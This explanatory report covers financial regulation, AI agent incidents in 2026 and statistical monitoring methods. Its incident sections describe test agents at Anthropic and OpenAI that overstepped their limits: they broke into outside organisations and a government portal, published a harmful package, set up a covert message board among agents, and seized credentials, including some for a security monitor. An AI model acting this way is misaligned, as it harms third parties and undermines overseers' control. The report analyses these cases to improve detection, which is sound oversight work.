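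ESMA also expects automatic blocks that traders cannot dismiss, and recommends adding softer warnings. A firm that outsources remains fully responsible, and its contract must let it monitor, suspend or terminate the trading without the provider's consent. This is the most useful point for a company that rents its agent from a vendor, because if it has to call the vendor to stop the agent, the vendor's response time adds to its own.

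Compliance with these rules is uneven. CMS reports that a 2022 supervisory exercise, five years after the regulation's date, found that practices for pre-trade controls varied and were not always robust.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, warns in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority a user intended to give, and that their reasoning may take so many steps that it is hard to audit. These warnings add no new time limit to the Market Access Rule.

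### Card payments leave time for a second look

Card payments also combine fast and slow checks. When a customer pays, the shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. Software at the network or the issuing bank calculates a fraud score from details such as the amount, the shop, the location and the card's recent use. The issuing bank then approves the payment, declines it or asks the customer for more proof of identity. This normally takes a second or two, and the score acts as a pre-execution check because it is calculated before the payment is approved.

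Approval reserves the money, but the shop usually receives it a day or more later. In the meantime, the bank can run slower analyses across many cards. For example, it might find that dozens of stolen cards had all been used at the same petrol station, and block other cards used there. These checks rarely cancel the purchase that prompted them, but they can prevent later fraud. If fraud gets through, the cardholder can dispute the payment weeks later, and the card networks have procedures for taking the money back from the shop.

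The second check is necessary because the first, made at the moment of payment, can use only the card's activity so far. A fraudster's first purchase may look like any other, and the next four may make the pattern obvious. As noted earlier, banks rarely block a stolen card within the first hour, so in practice they rely heavily on later checks and refunds.

### Instant payments take that time away

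A bank transfer can be much harder to reverse. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation (2024/886), an instant transfer must reach the payee's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to accept these transfers since January 2025 and offer to send them since October 2025. The payer cannot simply withdraw the order once the bank has it. The bank can ask for the money back afterwards, but getting it back generally depends on the payee's consent and on money being left in the account, and a fraudster will probably have moved it.

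When the recall period is close to zero, nearly every wrong payment is permanent. In the earlier example, the payables agent made about eight wrong payments before an automatic stop at 90 seconds, and the company could still recall all of them within ten minutes. If they had been instant transfers, about seven would already have reached their destination when the agent stopped.

The regulation therefore puts more of its protection before the transfer. Payers can set a maximum amount for instant transfers, per day or per payment. Their bank must also compare the payee's name with the account number and warn of any mismatch before the payer approves the transfer. That check could catch the "new bank details" fraud if the agent or somebody supervising it acts on the warning. Businesses may opt out of the name check when they submit many payments as a package, as a payables agent might well do.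 A company that uses an agent for this has a good reason not to opt out.

Sanctions screening, the search for customers whose assets the EU has frozen, moved in the opposite direction, from checking each transfer to checking customers daily. When banks screened individual transfers, a false match could hold up a payment for longer than ten seconds. For instant transfers, the regulation now requires each bank to check its own customers instead, at least once a day and immediately after any new sanctions. A daily review works better here than a check on each payment because the list of sanctioned people changes far less often than new payments arrive.

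The UK instead gives banks time to investigate. Since October 2024, a British bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days. The hold can protect even a single large payment, but it may also delay payment of a genuine invoice.

### Rules for agents that pay

Existing payment rules assume that a person looks at each transaction. In Britain and the EU, strong customer authentication requires the payer to prove their identity with two independent elements, such as a password and a phone, and to know the amount and the payee. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes how an agent could pay under these rules if the customer either authenticated once and let the agent reuse a token of that approval, or listed trusted merchants that need no further authentication. The list protects better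 against changed bank details, because a payment to an unlisted payee would go back to a person.

Payment networks have begun to regulate how users delegate payments to AI agents. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal briefing on US law, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the delegation in a "mandate" that the user cryptographically signs. A mandate may cover one particular basket of goods or a standing instruction with conditions such as a maximum price.

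A signed mandate proves what the user authorised and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent has understood the facts. If a mandate allows invoices of up to £5,000 and a fraudster sends one for £4,800, the signature is valid and the payment is within the limit. Mandates should still make monitoring easier. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons considers the core issue to be when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave it. A program can check that in seconds only if the authority is recorded in a form it can read.

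Revocation also affects who is liable for an agent's payments. In the US, according to Mondaq, someone who gives an agent their credentials is generally responsible for its payments, even when the agent goes beyond what the user intended. The main exceptions are payments made after the bank has been notified of the revocation and cases in which the bank breached its own security procedures. A user who switches off an agent on a phone but doesn't tell the bank may therefore remain liable if a copy of the credentials is still in use.

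American Express launched the first purchase protection by a card network for agent transactions in April 2026, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Such protection moves a loss from the customer to someone else. It does not make the agent stop any sooner, although whoever bears the loss has an incentive to pay for better monitoring.

In March, Payment Expert (2026) reported that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would consider whether agent payments require changes to regulation, although it usually applies existing rules to new technology. Agents are expected to manage customers' money "within agreed limits", according to a July review for the FCA covered in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). The UK government opened its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) the same month. According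 to a commentary by the law firm Ashfords, *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the government is seeking views on whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need to change.

The FCA's guidance of November 2026 comes closest to a monitoring duty. As summarised in The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, it expects regulated firms to understand how autonomous their systems are and which controls are needed to manage the risks in real time. It also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all. "Real time" is a much looser standard than the five seconds for trading and would be harder to enforce.

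The FCA's rules on major incidents will also extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Learning from near-misses could help a great deal. Knight, for example, might have benefited from drawing a broader lesson from its expensive mistake with test data in 2011. The same article cites a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Agents that move money on their own are therefore probably still a minority at these firms, and supervisors have some time to set limits before such agents become common.

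### The EU AI Act requires logs and a stop button, but no alert time

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires logging and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which it defines by their use. These duties set no deadline for detecting or stopping a harmful action. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep these logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires that the people in charge can detect and address anomalies, and can halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

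None of these articles sets a deadline for alerting someone after a harmful action, or for stopping the system after someone presses the button. The Act's fixed deadlines are for reports to the authorities. A provider normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, and less time in the most serious cases. The Act provides for a record and a means of stopping the system but, unlike Regulation 2017/589, does not limit the time between them. This is understandable because the Act covers systems as different as recruitment software and medical devices, and a five-second limit would be pointless for some and possibly too long for others. Technical standards or a provider's instructions could still set a limit for a particular system.

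Most agents that trade or make payments fall outside the Act's logging and oversight duties. CMS notes that the Act treats credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk, but not trading. Ordinary payments are not listed as high-risk either. A bank would have to meet these duties for an agent that decides on loans, but a company generally would not for an agent that pays suppliers.

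The EU has also postponed these duties. Those for the uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, were due in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws were due in August 2027 and now start on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

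## How late were the AI agent incidents of 2026 detected and stopped?

The rules for payments and trading set few deadlines for stopping an agent, and they do not cover agents that their developers are still testing. In July 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. In September, the Australian government announced that another OpenAI agent had got into one of its health data portals in June. The delays in these cases ranged from hours to months. Sometimes there was no alert, and sometimes people saw a signal but left the agent running.

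Most of these agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation, a test in which the developer gives a model hacking tasks to measure what it can do. The developer normally seals off the test environment and leaves out the safeguards it adds for customers. Such a test is hard to monitor because an agent that attacks a computer may be doing what the task requires. Monitoring therefore requires knowing whether that computer belongs to the test.

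### Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The earliest dated from April, 12 to 16 weeks before Anthropic identified it.

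Almost all of that time passed before anyone started the analysis, which took about a day. A weekly review with the same tools would probably have found the April incident in little more than a week. The review would still have needed to be accurate, because only about one run in 23,500 was harmful. A monitor that wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would have raised about 141 false alarms alongside the six real ones.

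The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no access, so they mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. The most serious incident involved four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 against one organisation. The model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the organisation's data. In all four runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on. A program that looked for such statements could have raised an alert during the run.

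In another incident, an internal research model compromised one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Nobody at Anthropic knew at the time that this incident had begun or ended.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. It had reached two of them when it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

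### A harmful package that was public for an hour

The remaining incident was much shorter. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automated defences removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from it to get into more of the company's infrastructure.

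An hourly review could have reported this hour-long incident too late. If the package went up at 10:01 and came down at 11:01, a review that started at 11:00 and took five minutes would report at 11:05, four minutes after the removal. With a random starting time, the earlier formula gives the chance of a report in time as (60 − 5)/60, or 92%. The table below also includes the 35-minute human response from the payments example, and assumes that every review recognises the problem.

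| Arrangement | Processing (min) | Chance of a report within the hour | Chance of removal within the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly review, logs arrive at once | 5 | 92% | 33% |
| Hourly review, logs arrive 18 minutes late | 23 | 62% | 3% |
| Daily review | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Streaming alert | 1 | 100% | 100% |

If the test software delivered its logs only at the end of each run, the hourly review could have done even worse. The 35 minutes may also be optimistic, because stopping the agent would not have removed the package from the registry, and Anthropic would have had to get PyPI to do that. Stopping the agent might still have protected the security company from the second intrusion.

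If a streaming alert had led to the package's removal after 36 minutes, and installations were spread evenly over the hour, nine of the 15 systems would still have run it and six would not. Fewer than six might have been spared, since automatic scanners may well install new packages soon after they appear.

An alert before publication would have been much better, and the model's early reasoning gave grounds for one. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. It also had to prepare at length before it could publish anything. A monitor that paused the run at the first statement could have prevented all the harm, but one that waited for the model's final conclusion would have let the run continue.

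Anthropic accepts that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It gives the same weight to other measures, such as reading transcripts and network logs more thoroughly and checking every route to the internet before a test. Checking the routes would probably have helped most, because it could have prevented all three incidents.

In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. He added that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The published facts support his criticism, because Anthropic started its review two days after another company disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic calls the review proactive, which is fair in the sense that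 no victim had complained.

He also asked whether anyone had noticed unusual outbound traffic before 23 July, whether Anthropic or Irregular had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. The remedy depends on the answers. If no logs were collected, faster analysis would not have helped. If they were, a simple rule that raised an alert on any internet connection could have worked, because a test environment with no internet access should produce none.

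### OpenAI had its first warning in May

OpenAI's staff received several signals before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. The agents had access to a shared server meant to supply software packages, but they also began using it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. OpenAI gives the following sequence of events in its August 2026 technical report.

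| Date | Signal | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | No stop | Agents continued to do both |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders investigated, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Agents kept control of the server for another week |
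| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity took the server down, and monitoring raised an alert | Staff took the server offline, revoked credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found | Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC | Agents gained more access in the meantime |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. The responders had already linked the alert to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also knew the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The network being scanned was OpenAI's own, which the test did not call for, although an alert about hacking might understandably look normal during a hacking test.

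The responders' knowledge also did not reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. More than a week later, during the repair of 5–6 July, those leaders did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so they dealt with the damaged server but not the behaviour that had damaged it. OpenAI had a rebuilt server online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. An agent reached the internet again about 47 hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July.

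Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach two weeks later, because the agents used a different weakness after the repair. But it would have ended that run's access to the server a week earlier, and a formal stop might have led senior staff to ask what the agents had been doing.

### When did Hugging Face notice?

Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), was published on Thursday 16 July and places detection "earlier this week", without a day or hour. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the IT company noze's summary of a later Hugging Face report, puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. Hugging Face must therefore have detected the intrusion before then, and on the same day if "this week" began on Monday.

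OpenAI dates the first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face production machine to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Exposure time was therefore at most 57 hours and 36 minutes. If the incident was detected on Monday, the detection delay was at least 43 hours, or at least three quarters of the exposure time. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also dates the entry into production to 11 July and the cut-off to 13 July.

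Some outlets date the start of the attack to 9 July because Hugging Face's count of the agents' actions begins then. The agents were still working from outside systems that day. Using 9 July would add about two days to the delay, but Hugging Face could not have seen most of that activity.

An hourly review could have caught this intrusion with hours to spare if it had recognised the evidence. The agents first ran a command on a production machine nearly eleven and a half hours after the first disclosure, and gained administrator access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after that. An alert on Saturday morning, followed by a stop within a few hours, would have prevented most of what came later.

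According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority enough at the time. A program that used a language model to sort security alerts eventually connected the signals. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The weekend may therefore have contributed to the delay, although the company does not say so.

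The agents took about 66% of their 17,613 recorded actions on that Saturday and Sunday, roughly four a minute. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so this is not a count of harmed actions. The failures could still have helped a defender, since a long series of failed attempts is often easier to notice than a single success.

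OpenAI took another week to learn that its agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs its exchange with Hugging Face from a conference talk by OpenAI. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, it contacted Hugging Face again about Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating its own agents. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because an attacker had used them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the attack without OpenAI's help.

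In late July, Forlini argued that if OpenAI had been entirely unaware of its agents' activities, its ability to monitor them responsibly would be in doubt. The August report shows that OpenAI knew about the behaviour that led to the breach, but not about the breach itself. Better detection would therefore have corrected only part of the problem.

### What the agents gained in five and a half hours

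The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, according to OpenAI, the agents made these gains:

| Time (UTC) | Time since the alert | What the agents had gained |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool |
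| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Full control of a machine beneath their sealed environment |
| Shortly after 16:35 | About 4 h 35 min | Access to a copy of a machine's disk |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | A new administrator account on the package server |
| 17:00 | 4 h 57 min | Control of connections that other agents in the test were using |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | The answer to the test they had originally been given |
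| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | (Responders begin stopping the runs) |

The agents completed their assigned task three minutes before anyone began to stop them. They might have ended this run themselves soon afterwards.

Nothing in the table happened in the first two and a half hours after the alert. Stopping the agents within that time would have prevented every gain listed, so a response time of two hours would have been nearly as good as one of two minutes. After 14:43, each extra hour of delay was much more harmful because the agents had credentials they could use to get further access. The credentials for the monitoring tool were particularly worrying, since an attacker who controls the monitor may be able to hide from it. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them in this way.

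The timeline does not show when a person first read the alert or decided it was serious, so the delay can't be divided into triage and revocation. 19 July was a Sunday, and 12:03 UTC was 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Some of the delay may have been the time it took to get the right people to a computer.

The figure of 5 hours and 34 minutes is also a minimum, because it ends at 17:37, when responders began stopping the runs. They deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 on 20 July, almost 13 hours after the alert. Early that day they also removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 parts of the package server that agents had used to exchange messages. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all remaining use of the research model most responsible for the breach.

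Some of the harm on 19 July happened because an earlier incident had gone undetected. Agents in a separate run found access material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to become administrators again, so an undetected incident can make the next one faster.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine, not taking a hacking test, when it got into a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

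Documents presented to the Australian parliament on 23 November added many of the missing times. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC), after failing to get non-public data from another government body. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

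Nobody noticed the access in June. OpenAI found it in a retrospective search covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented it internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised that delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

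Batch review then delayed the notification too. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, at an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. The agency's security team found it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, in what it called a "daily sweep" of the inbox. It had waited 35 and a half hours, far longer than a daily check should allow. Initial checks of the reported weakness began on Monday, and the team confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

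The agent's activity seems to have ended on the morning it began, and OpenAI had found no sign that the agent had kept its access. The delay still mattered because the agency apparently did not know until September about the weakness, which let someone read parts of the server's internal files without an account or a password. Anyone else who found it during those 12 weeks could have used it, though Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise. If OpenAI had sent the email on 12 August, repairs could have started about four weeks earlier.

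### No alert, or an alert without a decision

Anthropic's incidents and the Medicare breach were failures of detection. The developer had the records, but nobody received an alert to check them, so the detection delay grew until somebody searched the archive. Streaming oversight could have helped if its rules had recognised the behaviour, especially in the runs where the model wrote that it had reached a real system.

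By contrast, almost all of the exposure from OpenAI's problem in May and June was response time, as it was at Knight Capital, if the disallowed internet access of 26 May counts as the first harmful action. An internal team noticed the access at about that time, so detection delay was close to zero, but OpenAI began the broader stop 54 days later. Noticing the access an hour or even a day earlier would have changed very little.

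The agents took control of the package server at 20:15 UTC on 26 June, and the security alert came at some point the next day. Measured from the takeover, the detection delay was less than 28 hours. Staff didn't take the server offline until 5 July, eight days after the alert, so OpenAI's problem in June was with decisions. In July its problem was with detection. OpenAI's own detection delay for the breach of Hugging Face was more than eight days, and its response came too late to affect that attack.

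Hugging Face's tools recorded signs of the attack but did not produce an alert serious enough to make someone act. A company that measured only how quickly its sensors recorded an event might conclude that detection had worked.

A faster monitor would address only some of these failures. Before buying one, a company could check how long it took to decide what to do about each of its last few real alerts, and who had the authority to decide. If a decision took days, the money would be better spent on a rule for stopping the agent.

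### OpenAI's half-hour targets

OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. It is extending a system that monitors its models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every workload in which a model is connected to tools. Security and research staff should be notified within 30 minutes after the system flags something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

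On 27 June the run continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Now a run should stop unless the staff can show that the alert was false, so it should also stop when they are unsure.

The two targets would have made a large difference on 19 July. Counting from the alert at 12:03, OpenAI would have had until 13:03 to pause the runs, which was 100 minutes before the agents' first gain in the timeline. (This assumes that a pause takes effect almost at once. OpenAI was still developing tools to halt evaluations across the company, and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page.)

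The targets fit the June incident less well, because the responders on 27 June had an explanation for the alert. They could have counted it as a false alarm, or as a true alarm about behaviour that the test allowed, and neither classification would clearly have required a pause. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. That list would probably have helped more in June than the deadlines.

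An hour is still a long time for some incidents. That delay was tolerable in the Hugging Face attack, which developed over several days, although the agents averaged about 160 actions an hour, and about 320 on the busiest day. But the harmful package in the Anthropic incident was public for only about an hour in total. The half hour for notification alone is 360 times the five seconds that European rules allow for a trading alert.

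OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face if it had been running in July. This is plausible, given how much the agents wrote about what they were doing and how long they spent preparing. But OpenAI published no test of the claim, and it had already used the incident to improve its monitoring, so the system should detect this attack much more easily than one the company had not studied for weeks. OpenAI also did not say how many false alarms the same settings would have raised in all its other runs, so outsiders cannot judge whether staff would have taken the page seriously.

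A page sent one day before the breach would also have come after the warnings of May, June and early July. It would have helped only if the people who received it had paused the tests.

### The incidents side by side

Times are in UTC unless marked otherwise. "Recognition" is when an organisation understood that it had a real incident involving harm or unauthorised access.

| Case | Onset | First signal | Recognition | Stop |
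|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | April for the earliest | In some runs, the model's own written doubts, which nobody read at the time | 23–24 July, in a review of old runs | One model stopped itself; Anthropic halted all cyber evaluations on 23 July |
| Anthropic: the public package (one of the three) | Date not given | PyPI's automated defences, within about an hour | By 24 July at Anthropic | PyPI removed the package after about an hour |
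| OpenAI: package server and internet access | 26 May, 18:24, for internet access | About 26 May, from an internal team | 5 July in part; 19–20 July more fully | Partial on 5 July; runs stopped from 17:37 on 19 July |
| Hugging Face: production systems | 11 July, 04:38 | During the attack, at too low a priority | Probably 13 July at Hugging Face; 20 July at OpenAI | By 14:14 on 13 July, by Hugging Face |
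| OpenAI: research systems on 19 July | 19 July or earlier | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, hour not given | Begun at 17:37; clean-up continued on 20 July |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June, about 18:00–19:00 | None known before OpenAI's review | By 12 August at OpenAI; 15 September at Services Australia (local date) | Apparently ended by itself on the day of access |

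## How soon can a monitor tell that an agent has gone wrong?

Some faults can be detected from a single event. If a company has forbidden payments to a certain account, one payment to that account is conclusive, and so is one internet connection from a test environment that should have none. A monitor can raise an alert as soon as such an event arrives, so the detection delay is the time needed to deliver the event and check it.

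Other faults only change how often something happens. Suppose a checker flags every payment whose bank details differ from those on the supplier's previous invoice. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the checker flags 1% of the payables agent's payments even when the agent is working correctly. Under the fault from the earlier example, it flags 25%. A single flag could occur with or without the fault, so the monitor has to check several payments to tell whether the fault is present.

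The simplest rule is to alert on every flag. It would catch the fault after four payments on average, or 12 seconds at 20 payments a minute, but it would also raise a false alarm about every five minutes while the agent worked properly. In their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) say such rules are weak because they discard the information from everything before the latest event.

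Another common rule compares the recent rate of flags with the usual rate after every event, and alerts when the difference looks statistically significant. This rule raises too many false alarms because each comparison is another chance to mistake random variation for a fault. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested such a rule on systems in which one language model grades another's answers. On two datasets, the rule raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed. A test designed for continuous checking did so in 3%.

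### Adding up the evidence

The standard remedy is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed:

1. Score each event by the natural logarithm of how much likelier it is under the fault than under normal behaviour.
2. Add the score to the running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
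4. Raise an alert when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

As a formula, with p₁ for the event's probability under the fault and p₀ for its probability under normal behaviour:

**total = max(0, previous total + ln(p₁/p₀))**

In the payment example, a flag is 25 times as likely under the fault (25% against 1%), so it scores ln 25 = +3.22. A payment without a flag is slightly less likely under the fault (75% against 99%), so it scores ln(0.75/0.99) = −0.28. While the agent works properly, the average score is −0.24 and the total keeps falling back to zero. Under the fault, the average is 0.25 × 3.22 − 0.75 × 0.28 = +0.60, and the total climbs.

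Without the reset, one quiet day would leave the total about 7,000 units below zero. When a fault began, the total would have to climb all the way back before the monitor could raise an alert.

Here is how the first payments after the fault might go, with the threshold at 9.21:

| Payment after the fault begins | Flag? | Score | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | No | −0.28 each | 0, because of the reset |
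| 3 | Yes | +3.22 | 3.22 |
| 4–6 | No | −0.28 each | 2.39 |
| 7 | Yes | +3.22 | 5.60 |
| 8–9 | No | −0.28 each | 5.05 |
| 10 | Yes | +3.22 | 8.27 |
| 11–14 | No | −0.28 each | 7.16 |
| 15 | Yes | +3.22 | 10.38, alert |

Any four flags within 17 payments reach this threshold. If 25% of payments are flagged, the fourth flag arrives on average at the 16th payment.

### Trading delay against false alarms

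A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. On average, at least e^threshold normal events pass before a false alarm, a bound that *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) derives. A company that accepts one false alarm per 10,000 payments can therefore set the threshold at ln 10,000 = 9.21. Each payment under the fault adds 0.60 on average, so the total takes about 15 payments to get there:

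**average delay in events ≈ ln(normal events per false alarm) / average score under the fault**

| Rule | One false alarm per | Time between false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on every flag | 100 payments | 5 minutes | 4 payments, 12 seconds |
| CUSUM, threshold 9.21 | 10,000 payments | 8 hours | 15 payments, 46 seconds |
| CUSUM, threshold 13.82 | 1,000,000 payments | 35 days | 23 payments, 70 seconds |

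An hourly review, by comparison, has waited for up to 1,200 payments before it even begins.

The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms 100 times rarer adds less than half a minute to the delay. The agent makes about two more wrong payments in that time. Most companies would probably accept that to get one false alarm every five weeks instead of three a day.

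These delays are first-order approximations that leave out how far the last flag carries the total past the threshold. Individual incidents also vary widely around the average, and in about one in 75, the first 15 payments contain no flag. False alarms should be several times rarer here than the table shows, because e^threshold is only a minimum for the average gap between them.

The delay also depends on how well the checker separates faulty behaviour from normal behaviour. If a fault raised the share of payments flagged to only 5%, a CUSUM set up for that fault, with one false alarm per 10,000 payments, would need about 223 payments, or 11 minutes, to detect it. If the share rose to only 2%, it would need about 2,350 payments, or two hours. Streaming then has little advantage over an hourly review, because an hour's payments don't contain enough evidence for either method to detect the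 fault.

In theory, no other rule could do much better than CUSUM with the same checker. Lorden (1971) measured a rule by its average delay in the worst case, considering every time the fault could begin and everything that could have happened before it. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he showed that CUSUM's delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become very rare. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that Moustakides (1986) later proved CUSUM exactly optimal on Lorden's measure.

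The proofs assume that events are independent. They also assume that normal events all follow one known set of probabilities and that events after the change all follow another, as Xie and colleagues set out. The payment example satisfies these assumptions because its numbers are invented.

### A thousand false alerts for nine true ones

Even a very accurate monitor can overwhelm its operators with false alerts if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose also that a monitor judges each action separately, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Each day it would raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

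At 30 minutes of triage each, the false alerts would take 500 hours a day, the full working day of more than 60 people. Staff would probably stop reading them instead. Catching every harmful action would add only one true alert, so the improvement has to come from lowering the 0.1% false positive rate. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 9 normal actions in a million.

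The easiest way to reduce this burden is to give alerts severity levels. A payment to a forbidden account could page someone at once, while a first change of bank details goes on a list to review that afternoon. With CUSUM, an alert could go on the list when the total passes 9.21 and page someone only if the total passes 13.82. Far fewer false alerts would then interrupt anyone, though they would be just as frequent. The danger is that a real incident may be given the lower level, as happened at Hugging Face.

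*Recursive Governance* (2026) tested a version with "soft" and "hard" flags in a simulation of 17 agents. All seven agents with simulated drift received hard flags, and the ten healthy ones received none. But the drifting agents were 3.3 to 8.3 times over their thresholds, so the test provides little evidence about borderline cases, which are the reason for having soft flags.

A monitor can reduce false alerts by combining signals, for example by requiring two checks to agree before it raises an alert. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, about one false alert a day would remain, along with 8 true ones. If it repeated half of the first check's mistakes, 500 false alerts a day would remain. This is a concern when language models do the checking, because *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that their errors are correlated. Pairing a fixed rule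 with a model is likely to help more than pairing two similar models.

Adding more signals to a monitor can improve detection only modestly in practice. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a way to find runs in which a customer-service agent failed without any error message. The method scored each run by how much the model's internal activity differed from that in successful runs. A failed run scored higher than a successful one 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding signals from the text and from tool errors raised this to 81.3%.

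Per-agent baselines remove a different kind of false alert. An agent that registers new suppliers sees unfamiliar bank details all day, so a monitor tuned to the payables agent would constantly raise alarms about it. In *Recursive Governance*, three healthy agents were more than 20% over their thresholds under one way of calculating the baseline and comfortably below them under another, although their behaviour was the same in both cases.

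### When agents do not fit the assumptions

A monitor can raise false alarms when an agent's normal work changes. Suppose the company buys a competitor and the payables agent starts paying that firm's suppliers, so the checker now flags 10% of good payments. The average score rises from −0.24 to +0.07, so the total climbs even though nothing is wrong, and the monitor raises a false alarm every few minutes. The average score becomes positive once the checker flags more than about 8% of good payments.

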